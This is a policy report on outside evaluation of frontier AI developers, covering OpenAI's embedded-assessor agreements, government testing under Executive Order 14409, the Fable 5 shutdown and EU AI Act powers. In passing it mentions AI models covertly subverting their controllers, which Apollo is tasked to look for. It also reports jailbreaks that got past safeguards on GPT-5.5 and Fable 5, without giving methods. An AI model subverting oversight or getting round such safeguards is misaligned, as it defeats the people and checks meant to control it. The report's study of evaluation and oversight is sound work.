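A report that METR published on 5 November showed how much a company can withhold without vetoing anything. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR studied Anthropic's data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed its staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks nearly twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to the use of AI in Anthropic's own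 research, but this estimate was also very uncertain.

Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the report. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR said the company had removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions. Readers can therefore see METR's conclusions but must take much of the reasoning on trust, more than METR thinks ideal.

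Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged that the company had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. He gave two reasons in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive, and publishing them could show other developers how to go faster, adding to the risks that worried METR. Both reasons are plausible, but because both favor withholding the details, an outsider cannot tell whether Anthropic would have published the evidence if safety had been the only concern.

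McCandlish said that this work had begun well before the embedded programme and was separate from it, so the report is not a test of the October terms. But the outcome might have been much the same under those terms, or under the Evaluator Forum's conditions, which also allow a company to protect critical intellectual property. In Anthropic's favour, METR published the finding even though it was awkward for a company whose chief executive had just called for a slowdown and which was preparing to sell shares to the public.

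### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. The dismissals raised the question of what an employee may safely say to an external evaluator.

OpenAI says an internal investigation found that the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that it did not fire them for raising safety concerns or speaking out. In its first statement, OpenAI said they had mishandled information "outside established company procedures", according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. The Journal later reported, in an article carried by the Hindustan Times, that OpenAI began investigating a leak after the news site The Information published a story on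 1 September about a new technique in OpenAI's latest model, Astra. The company suspected the three of telling an external safety researcher about the internal designs of its models. Security staff examined their phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages on Signal. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company had not approved Signal for this use, but that using it was not the only reason for the firings.

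The researchers say they have never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company. Korbak says OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He wrote that "talking to METR was my job" in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes OpenAI really fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

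Balesni says OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He had been working on a proposal that companies should not build models whose reasoning people cannot read. He says OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, and that he afterwards shared a version with Greenblatt that contained no company secrets. METR had brought Greenblatt in to help analyse the Hugging Face logs and has since hired him. According to Balesni, OpenAI's investigators suspected Greenblatt of passing information to The Information, which Greenblatt denies doing.

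Wang, by contrast, says OpenAI told her it was firing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove that access nearly a year earlier, and that she immediately reported opening a sensitive message by mistake. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself.

It is unclear from the public record who is right. OpenAI has not said what information it believes the three mishandled, and because some messages were set to disappear, there is little evidence to confirm either account. Either way, the case shows why written rules would help. Without them, an engineer who explains a system to an evaluator cannot be sure whether she is doing what the company asked or giving away a secret. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties, and he wants companies to set clear rules for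 contact between staff and auditors.

In a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee on 8 October, the three urged the company to keep working with external evaluators. Korbak and Balesni feared OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to drop METR. OpenAI replied that it agreed with the letter's recommendations and was still committed to outside evaluation. The following month it signed a new agreement with METR, which gives METR much less than the arrangement at Anthropic does.

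### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It called them the first phase of its embedded assessments and said they supported its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the American government. Depending on the task, the assessors receive what OpenAI calls "some of the same internal resources our researchers use" (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). These can include source code, training data, saved versions of models, monitoring systems and conversations with staff.

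OpenAI gave each organisation its own task:

- Apollo will look for subversion, in which a model covertly works against the people and safeguards meant to control it. It will assess four claims: that training did not encourage subversion, that demanding tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning to date, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for good results. METR can sample saved versions of the model and read the records of what it did. It decides what to look for within that run. The two sides have also agreed in principle on an assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but in November they were still discussing its scope.
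- Transluce will examine whether OpenAI's own alignment tests, which it runs after training, are good enough. In 2027 it plans to study how the company uses the results to decide whether a model is ready for release.
- Goodfire specialises in interpretability, which is the study of what goes on inside a model. Its researchers will help OpenAI monitor and debug training.

Apollo has published the most about its terms. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces much of what Apollo and OpenAI announced. Apollo's access covers only the claims, models and periods agreed with OpenAI. If Apollo finds no attempts at subversion, that result will provide little evidence about models and months outside the agreement. Even within those limits, OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual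 property, but it has agreed not to withhold information merely because it looks bad for the company.

OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest names. If an employee OpenAI has not chosen contacts Apollo's team, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo must also send follow-up questions about confidential matters through OpenAI, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026).

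Apollo will publish two reports, one on the incentives that training creates and one on testing, internal use and detection. Each will describe Apollo's methods, its conclusions and the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

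Under a separate rule, Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI provides an attestation, a formal statement confirming it. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a month. Apollo can report the shutdown if it finds the gap in the logs. If it has no access to those logs and OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say only that OpenAI declined and that this limits its conclusions.

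Apollo's agreement gives OpenAI no general veto over findings, and OpenAI may not suppress a conclusion because it is unwelcome. But the attestation rule gives OpenAI something close to a veto over any fact that Apollo can learn only from OpenAI's staff. The terms are still better than those of METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol a few months earlier, when OpenAI could block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information.

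The terms for METR, Transluce and Goodfire are less certain. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can publish their findings after it redacts confidential information, according to Boise State Public Radio. By that account, OpenAI can redact findings but not veto their publication. It remains unclear who decides what is confidential, and whether the protection Apollo describes for unfavourable findings also covers the other three. These questions matter least for Goodfire, which will publish some of what it learns but works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

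The agreements also differ in length. Apollo is sending six people for four months but has not said when they will start. OpenAI tied METR's first assessment to a single training run, and Transluce's work extends into 2027. OpenAI says more embedded work will follow, but it has not promised the continuous assessment that Charnock and colleagues recommend.

### Is this employee-like access?

Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow, that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. An evaluator who reads only finished reports may never learn that engineers disagreed about them. Korbak said that auditors needed real employee-level access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". He called Altman's September promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted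 to walk back quietly.

Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, is glad the agreements exist, since nobody forced OpenAI to sign them, and he thinks the four organisations are good choices. But he does not think the agreements fulfil Altman's pledge, and he notes that OpenAI's announcement mentioned the White House Accord but not the pledge. He also says Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. If so, it would be hard to reconcile with the Evaluator Forum's condition that evaluators do no other significant business with the companies they assess. He relays a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down, which suggests that Goodfire values its independence.

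OpenAI replied that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and can get official statements about things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on frontier assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, and had chosen those that matter most for assessing its key safety claims.

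Six people with four months to test a specific claim may learn more about it than they would by investigating the whole company. METR also has real freedom within its one training run. But a narrow task suits problems that OpenAI already knows to ask about. The Hugging Face break-in surprised the company, and an evaluator limited to agreed questions and approved interviewees is less likely to find the next problem that OpenAI doesn't expect.

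The lack of standards is a weak excuse, because by November OpenAI could have drawn on the Evaluator Forum's letter and METR's proposals, and Anthropic had already given six METR staff access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. Altman's promise remains unfulfilled, since an evaluator who needs the company's permission before talking to an engineer does not have an employee's access. Apollo says a truly independent assessment requires employee-level access, and calls its pilot an ambitious first step towards broader rights.

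## Government testing by agreement: the British and American institutes and Executive Order 14409

Neither UK AISI nor CAISI, the British and American government testing institutes, has the legal power to demand access to a model. They depend on what developers agree to, as do private evaluators, who have nobody to appeal to when a developer turns them away.

### Access by goodwill

UK AISI has gained substantial access to frontier models through developers' goodwill. In April 2026 Anthropic decided that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at finding and exploiting security flaws for a public release. It limited access to American organisations and UK AISI, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Central banks and intelligence agencies in other countries worried that this put them at a disadvantage. Anthropic chose to give UK AISI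 access and could have refused. Voluntary access can also be brief, as when UK AISI had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

By May 2026 CAISI had testing agreements with five developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and had completed more than 40 evaluations. Developers gave it models with reduced safeguards. Its staff could also test in classified settings, where they could use secret information about how real attackers work, but the public learns less about the results of those tests.

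CAISI has no permanent legal basis, so an administration can change its work or close it without an act of Congress. The Commerce Department runs CAISI and picks its director. In April 2026 the department reportedly dropped its choice for the job, the former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, during his onboarding. The job reportedly went to Chris Fall, a former director of the Energy Department's Office of Science. CAISI therefore depends on the goodwill of the officials above it as well as the companies.

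### UK AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public in April 2026. UK AISI had tested it and found it to be the most capable model in the world at individual cyber tasks. The model could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. Transformer described it as about as good as Mythos Preview at carrying out a cyberattack, or slightly worse.

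Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from the public. OpenAI instead relied on safeguards that were supposed to make GPT-5.5 refuse worrying cyber requests unless they came from people OpenAI had vetted.

UK AISI also tested those safeguards. After six hours of work, its experts found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across requests rather than for just one. OpenAI says it fixed the problem, and that its own campaigns with outside testers confirmed that the launched version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. But OpenAI launched the model even though UK AISI could not properly test whether the final version of the safeguards worked.

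Shakeel Hashim, who wrote Transformer's account, complained that the public had only OpenAI's word that the new safeguards worked, and that a company has no obligation to listen to the institutes it allows to test its models. He did not claim that GPT-5.5 was dangerous. The safeguards might hold, and OpenAI also monitors requests and bans suspicious accounts.

OpenAI responded to UK AISI's finding with a fix that probably made the product safer. But OpenAI also decided what counted as a fix, who would check it, and whether to wait for UK AISI's check before releasing the model. Repeating a six-hour test would not take long, even with setup time. OpenAI could release the model unless somebody stopped it, so it lost nothing by leaving the check unfinished.

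### What Executive Order 14409 sets up

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which offers the American government a look at the most capable models before other outsiders get them. Mythos Preview had prompted it. In April the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Section 3 of the order, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, works like this:

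1. **Benchmark.** The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how capable AI models are at cyber operations. They share the results with developers "as appropriate".
2. **Designation.** A model that passes a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes this determination after consulting other officials, including the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. Only cyber ability counts, so a model that could help make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify.
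3. **Request.** A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still developing meets the threshold.
4. **Access.** If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property apply.
5. **Partners.** The developer and the government work together to select those trusted partners, which get the model early. The stated aims are to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.
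6. **No licence.** Nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 does not specify whether "access" means a chat window or the model's weights, whether the government gets a version with reduced safeguards, or what happens if the government finds something alarming. It does not mention CAISI, although the three agencies must consult CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Another section denies everyone the right to enforce the order in court, so a developer could not sue under it if an official mishandled its secrets.

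Thirty days is also a maximum. That is 20 to 22 working days, about the minimum that Charnock and colleagues recommend for black-box testing. The 30 days end when the developer releases the model to other trusted partners, which may be well before the public release. The government might be able to keep testing between the two releases, but the order does not provide for that.

In May Trump had abandoned a draft that gave the government 90 days, and an early version would have made the arrangement compulsory. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) describes the cut to 30 days as a compromise between officials worried about national security and officials opposed to regulation. Ninety days would have been too long for the industry's pace, since OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April and previewed its successor, GPT-5.6, about two months later. But the cut also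 left testers only a third as much time to look for problems.

### The unpublished framework

The agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework for carrying out section 3. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that it was finished but did not describe its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, added that the White House would not say who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

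In September a coalition from the left and the right called for the review framework to be published. The large companies had already read it in a preview that largely left out open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to use. Stan (2026) argued in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that this favours the leading companies, since a small developer can hardly prepare for a review whose rules it has never seen.

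The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it, including which models it covered and whether it prevented American developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could shut out UK AISI even if OpenAI or Anthropic wanted to give it access.

### Why Claude Fable 5 went offline

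Ten days after Trump signed an order that ruled out compulsory licensing, his Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw a model it had released.

Anthropic had launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. The security specialist Alex Stamos explained in an interview (Hendrix, 2026, *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*) that Fable 5 is built on the same base as Mythos 5, a more restricted model, but that Anthropic trained it to refuse requests for offensive hacking and added a filter to catch malicious prompts. Researchers at Amazon reportedly found a way around these protections. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then phoned someone in the administration, according to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*.

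In a private letter on the evening of 12 June, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to order Anthropic to cut off both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody. Fable 5 came back on 1 July, as the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* recounts.

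Anthropic argued that other models already on the market could do what the Amazon researchers had demonstrated, and that people who defend computer systems do it routinely. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter that Stamos helped organise. A senior White House official told Politico anonymously that the administration had turned to export controls only after hours of "begging" Anthropic to cooperate. The government did not publicly disclose a specific threat, so outsiders cannot judge whether the danger justified the order.

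In April UK AISI got past GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours, and OpenAI released the model after a fix the institute could not check. In June Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards, and the model was offline within days. The second jailbreak may have been more serious, but the two governments also had different powers. UK AISI could only tell OpenAI what it had found, while the US Commerce Department could order Anthropic to shut Fable 5 down. The department still needed Anthropic's consent to test the model before launch, because CAISI, which it runs, tests Anthropic's models only by agreement.

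To get the controls lifted, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations. The two sides negotiated the deal in private, and the Atlantic Council points out that it gives the next company no clear guidance.

The next case was OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which the company released on 26 June only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had planned an open launch and was limiting the release at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had told OpenAI it could release the model broadly.

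Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) argues that these events amount to de facto licensing. Nobody ordered OpenAI to wait, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic, and Conner argues that a programme is not voluntary if the government punishes companies that decline its requests. That seems right for June and July. It is less clear that the system will last, because the administration has published nothing that would bind it to treat the next model the same way.

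### Objections to the order

Critics of the order argue that the NSA has too much control over the designation. Under the order, the NSA's director makes "such a determination", which could refer to where the threshold lies, whether a particular model has reached it, or both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads it as both, and warns that no outsider could catch a mistake.

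There are reasonable arguments for some of this secrecy. A published benchmark would show attackers what the government worries about, and developers could train their models to score just below the threshold. The director must also consult other agencies, but consultation is not an independent check. Someone outside the NSA could review the test questions while keeping them secret.

The Federation therefore proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. The centres' contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from developers, and they already have secure buildings and suitable staff. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. Using the centres would add time and cost, which the Federation considers manageable, and could well catch technical errors. It would protect less against political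 pressure, because the centres work under contract for the Defense Department, which includes the NSA.

The order states the purpose of giving trusted partners early access but provides no criteria for choosing them. Early access is valuable because a security firm or a bank can use the model to find its own weak points before attackers have the same tool. In Conner's example, an administration not bound by public rules could secretly decide before an election that the Republican National Committee was a trusted partner and that its Democratic counterpart was not.

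Companies had not been following public criteria either. On the day Trump signed the order, Anthropic announced that it was expanding access to Mythos from roughly 50 organisations to 200, and it chose them itself. The selection process was already closed, but the order adds a government that can reward its friends. Published criteria would help prevent that. The Federation wants NIST to write them in consultation with the NSA and CISA, based on what an organisation does.

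The administration, which was already in conflict with Anthropic, could also use early access against companies it dislikes. Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, warned that the order could "open the door to potential weaponization" against any company in conflict with the administration.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The dispute began over a contract. Anthropic wanted to stop the military from using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes, according to Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026). In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that it usually reserves for foreign adversaries and that bars defence contractors from using the company's technology.

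Anthropic sued. In April, appeals judges refused to limit the label temporarily but kept the case to decide it on the merits, and it was still open when Fable 5 returned in July. Meanwhile, the NSA was reportedly using Mythos Preview. If so, one part of the Defense Department was relying on a company that the department had officially declared a risk, which makes it harder to believe that the label was purely about security.

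The dispute is good evidence that this administration will use a security measure against an American company that refuses its contract terms. It also affects how free Anthropic is to refuse access under the order. RUSI observes that a company with this label has little leverage to refuse unless it will accept further consequences.

But the dispute does not show that officials have misused the order itself. The Fable 5 shutdown and its timing are consistent with a grudge, but the government may instead have been alarmed by a jailbreak and had no better tool. Two weeks later, it asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, even though OpenAI had signed its own Pentagon contract for classified work and was not in a similar fight. Conner, a harsh critic of the administration, concedes that its action on Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar.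 Because the criteria are secret, neither explanation can be ruled out, and a disfavoured company could not prove that officials had treated it differently.

### The White House Accord and outside auditors

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary agreement with no legal force. Each company agreed to monitor its models with internal controls, have an internal team check those controls, work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, and appoint a board committee to receive the reports. According to NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), Trump called the agreement "morally binding".

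According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the outside auditor's task is to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". That is narrower than assessing whether a model is safe. Suppose a company's monitoring is designed to raise an alarm when an AI agent contacts an outside server, and it reliably does so. The auditor can report that the monitoring works as intended, even if the agent could do serious damage without contacting any server.

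The companies also keep control over who does the auditing. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, points out that the Accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or prescribe one testing method. Instead, the signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a giant loophole in the deal and asks who audits the AI auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter requirements, but the question is fair, because a company that can pick any auditor and any method can pick undemanding ones.

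Still, the Accord was a real change for this administration. Officials had distrusted many of the groups best placed to do such reviews because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favour slower AI development. Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". Some of the distrusted groups have since met CAISI. The Accord also leaves open the possibility that its steps will become law. Critics who want compulsory rules would prefer to make them law now.

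On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the six companies to set dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how they planned to put their internal controls into practice. They committed to minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and would "aim" to have their board committees meet by then.

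These dates make it easier to check whether a company has kept its promises, but none concerns what the auditors may examine or publish. OpenAI had already presented its November agreements with Apollo, METR and two other organisations as support for its commitments under the Accord. Since those agreements differ widely in scope, a company could apparently meet the December deadline with either a thorough review or a very limited one.

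### Who runs the international joint tests

Government institutes can also depend on each other. UK AISI and CAISI belong to a ten-member international network that has published three joint testing exercises. The November study *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) used the published reports to work out what each member had contributed.

They distinguish between deciding what to test and controlling the resources a test needs, such as computing power, funding and access to the models. In all three exercises, the institutes that led the work also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. In the February 2025 exercise, for example, Singapore ran the tests for ten languages on its own platform and wrote the guide that other members used to label the models' answers.

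Kenya is the network's only African member. In February 2025 its institute labelled answers in Kiswahili and wrote the analysis for that language. Kenya contributed more in July 2025, when the network tested AI agents, by building new tasks and tools on fraud, phishing and impersonation. Only one other member outside the leadership added new tasks. Kenyan staff are listed as co-authors of the reports, but a lead institute ran Kenya's tasks and scored them with its own instruments. Of the four members outside the leadership that contributed substantially to the design of that exercise, only Kenya ran no models.

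Money does not fully explain the difference, because Canada is a rich country and also has no documented record of running models in any of the three exercises. Australia ran them in two, and France, South Korea and the EU AI Office ran them in the exercise on agents. The reports do not show whether Kenya and Canada wanted a larger role, and a small institute might sensibly prefer to write good tasks and let others pay for the computing.

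The division of work can still affect the results. In the exercise on agents, the automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. No Indian institute took part, and Kenya's staff could judge the Kiswahili answers but did not control the scoring tools. Adan and colleagues say that the people best placed to notice the errors had the least control over the tools, but do not claim that this caused the errors.

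The study also examined twelve African evaluation projects, including Kenya's work in two of the joint exercises. Where African teams designed an evaluation but did not control the resources it required, they never achieved more than partial independence. This follows partly from the study's definition of independence, which includes the ability to run and repeat a test, and twelve cases are too few for a statistical conclusion. Even so, an institute that cannot repeat a test cannot check whether a developer's next model has the same problem.

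Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant in a joint test get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work. The lead institutes could share their tools and computing power immediately, but they would need the developer's permission to give another government access to a closed model.

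## The European Union: outside evaluation as a legal duty

Unlike the British and American institutes, the European Commission has the legal power to demand access to a model. Since 2 August 2026 it has also been able to fine a developer that refuses. These powers come from the EU's AI Act, which the Commission's AI Office enforces against developers of general-purpose models.

The Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, but it does not require them to invite outside evaluators. Developers make that commitment by signing the Code of Practice, a separate document they can use to show how they comply with the Act. The Commission therefore has a legal right of access to the models, while private evaluators depend on this voluntary commitment.

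### What developers promise under the Code

Independent experts drafted the Code, and the EU published it in July 2025. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. The rules on evaluators are in the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). These rules apply to models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale dangers specific to the most advanced models. Signatories must always examine four such dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and manipulation of whole populations or important decision-makers.

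Appendix 3.5 contains the central promise that "Signatories will ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". These evaluations are in addition to the company's own tests. Evaluators must know the risk in question, have experience of testing models, keep information secure and agree to protect commercial secrets. To count as independent, they must not depend on the company financially, operationally or for management, and the company must not control how they reach their conclusions. The Code does not settle whether a fee or free computing credits would make an evaluator financially dependent. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop that the AI Office has since held on evaluators' qualifications and independence.

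A company can skip external evaluation if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on quick benchmarks, apart from small gains that don't materially raise the risk. The company must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, and know of no difference in its abilities, tendencies or safeguards that would materially raise the risk. The reference model must be one the company knows well, usually its own. It must have gone through the Code's full risk assessment or been on the market before the Code came out.

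A company may also go ahead without external evaluators if it started looking early and still could not appoint qualified ones. The Code's example of a proper search is a public call open for 20 business days. A company that goes ahead on this basis must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable.

### What "appropriate" access means

Samwald and colleagues define "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or reducing systemic risk. Under Appendix 3.4, external evaluators should get the same kinds of support as the company's own testers:

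- **Access** that is adequate for rigorous tests. As appropriate, this includes the model's internal activity, its raw scores for possible outputs, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. The company must consider the security risks of deeper access and guard against them.
- **Information** suited to the risk and the test, such as the standing instructions given to the model, relevant training data and earlier test results.
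- **Time** to design, debug, run and analyse the tests. The Code gives "at least 20 business days" as appropriate for most risks and methods.
- **Resources**, including enough computing for long and repeated runs, and engineers who can fix bugs or refusals that make the model look weaker than it is.

The company may not store or analyse evaluators' inputs or the model's outputs without the evaluators' express permission. This makes it harder for the company to learn the test questions and train its next model to pass.

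After release, signatories must give an adequate number of external evaluators free access to the most capable version on sale, its chain of thought and a version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer. They may not retaliate against these evaluators by suing them or blocking their accounts, as long as the evaluators follow rules on matters such as user data and the disclosure of security flaws. This protection resembles the safe harbour that the Stanford researchers found missing in early 2025, although it covers only evaluators the company has selected under its published criteria. A company can normally delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days. Appendix 3.5 contains no comparable time limit for evaluators who test before release.

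### The Commission's own powers

Article 91 of the Act allows the European Commission to request the documents developers must keep, along with any further information it needs to check compliance. A scientific panel of independent experts can ask the Commission to make such a request. The Commission must state the request's legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

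If those answers are not enough to judge compliance, *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate the model. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks in the EU, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel. In either case, it must first consult the AI Board, where officials represent the member states. The Commission may appoint independent experts to run the tests, so the developer does not choose them.

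The Commission can request access through an API, which lets software send requests to a model, or by "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Source code shows how the developer's software works, but the model's abilities are in its weights, which the article does not mention. The law firm CMS reported that the Commission's draft of the detailed rules would let it require the weights and access to the infrastructure that hosts them. The draft also required "timely and effective access", according to LexisNexis' *Commission consults on EU AI Act implementing regulation for evaluations and proceedings*. The final rules took effect on 10 August 2026. They cover the technical means of access and the selection of experts, as the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* explains.

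Under Article 93, the Commission may request that a developer reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The developer can offer its own remedies in talks with the AI Office, and the Commission can make them binding. Although these are called requests, a developer that ignores one can face a fine.

Article 93 lets the Commission make developers comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation and similar duties, but the clause omits Article 55, which contains the duties on systemic risk. The Commission can request measures to reduce such a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The clause on restricting or recalling a model has no such condition, although any measure must be "necessary and appropriate". On paper, the Commission may therefore need less evidence to request a recall than to request better safeguards. The EU's courts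 seem very unlikely to read the article that way, but nobody has tested it.

*Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3 per cent of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million. The Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act, fails to answer a request for information, refuses access to a model or ignores a requested measure. It must first share its preliminary findings and hear the developer's side. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

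Breaking the Code is not on that list, so if a signatory failed to bring in external evaluators, the Commission would have to show that the signatory had also broken the Act. The Commission must take promises under the Code into account when it sets a fine, but following the Code does not conclusively prove that a company has complied with the law.

### What the Commission has done so far

Before it could enforce these rules, the Commission, like other outside evaluators, depended on developers' goodwill for access to models. In May 2026 OpenAI offered it access to GPT-5.5 Cyber. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos had produced no access. The Commission's spokesman would not say whether it had asked for any.

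Developers' duties had applied since 2 August 2025, with special rules for models already on the market by then, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). From 2 August 2026, the AI Office could enforce those duties by demanding documents, running evaluations, requiring corrections and issuing fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

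The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. One set covered security, the monitoring of models after release and independent external evaluations, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but Mätzler, whose firm represents some of the developers, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He adds that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

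The Commission has not named the recipients, though Arab48 reported that they included Chinese companies. In October the Commission was still reviewing the replies. A request for information does not mean that the recipient has done anything wrong.

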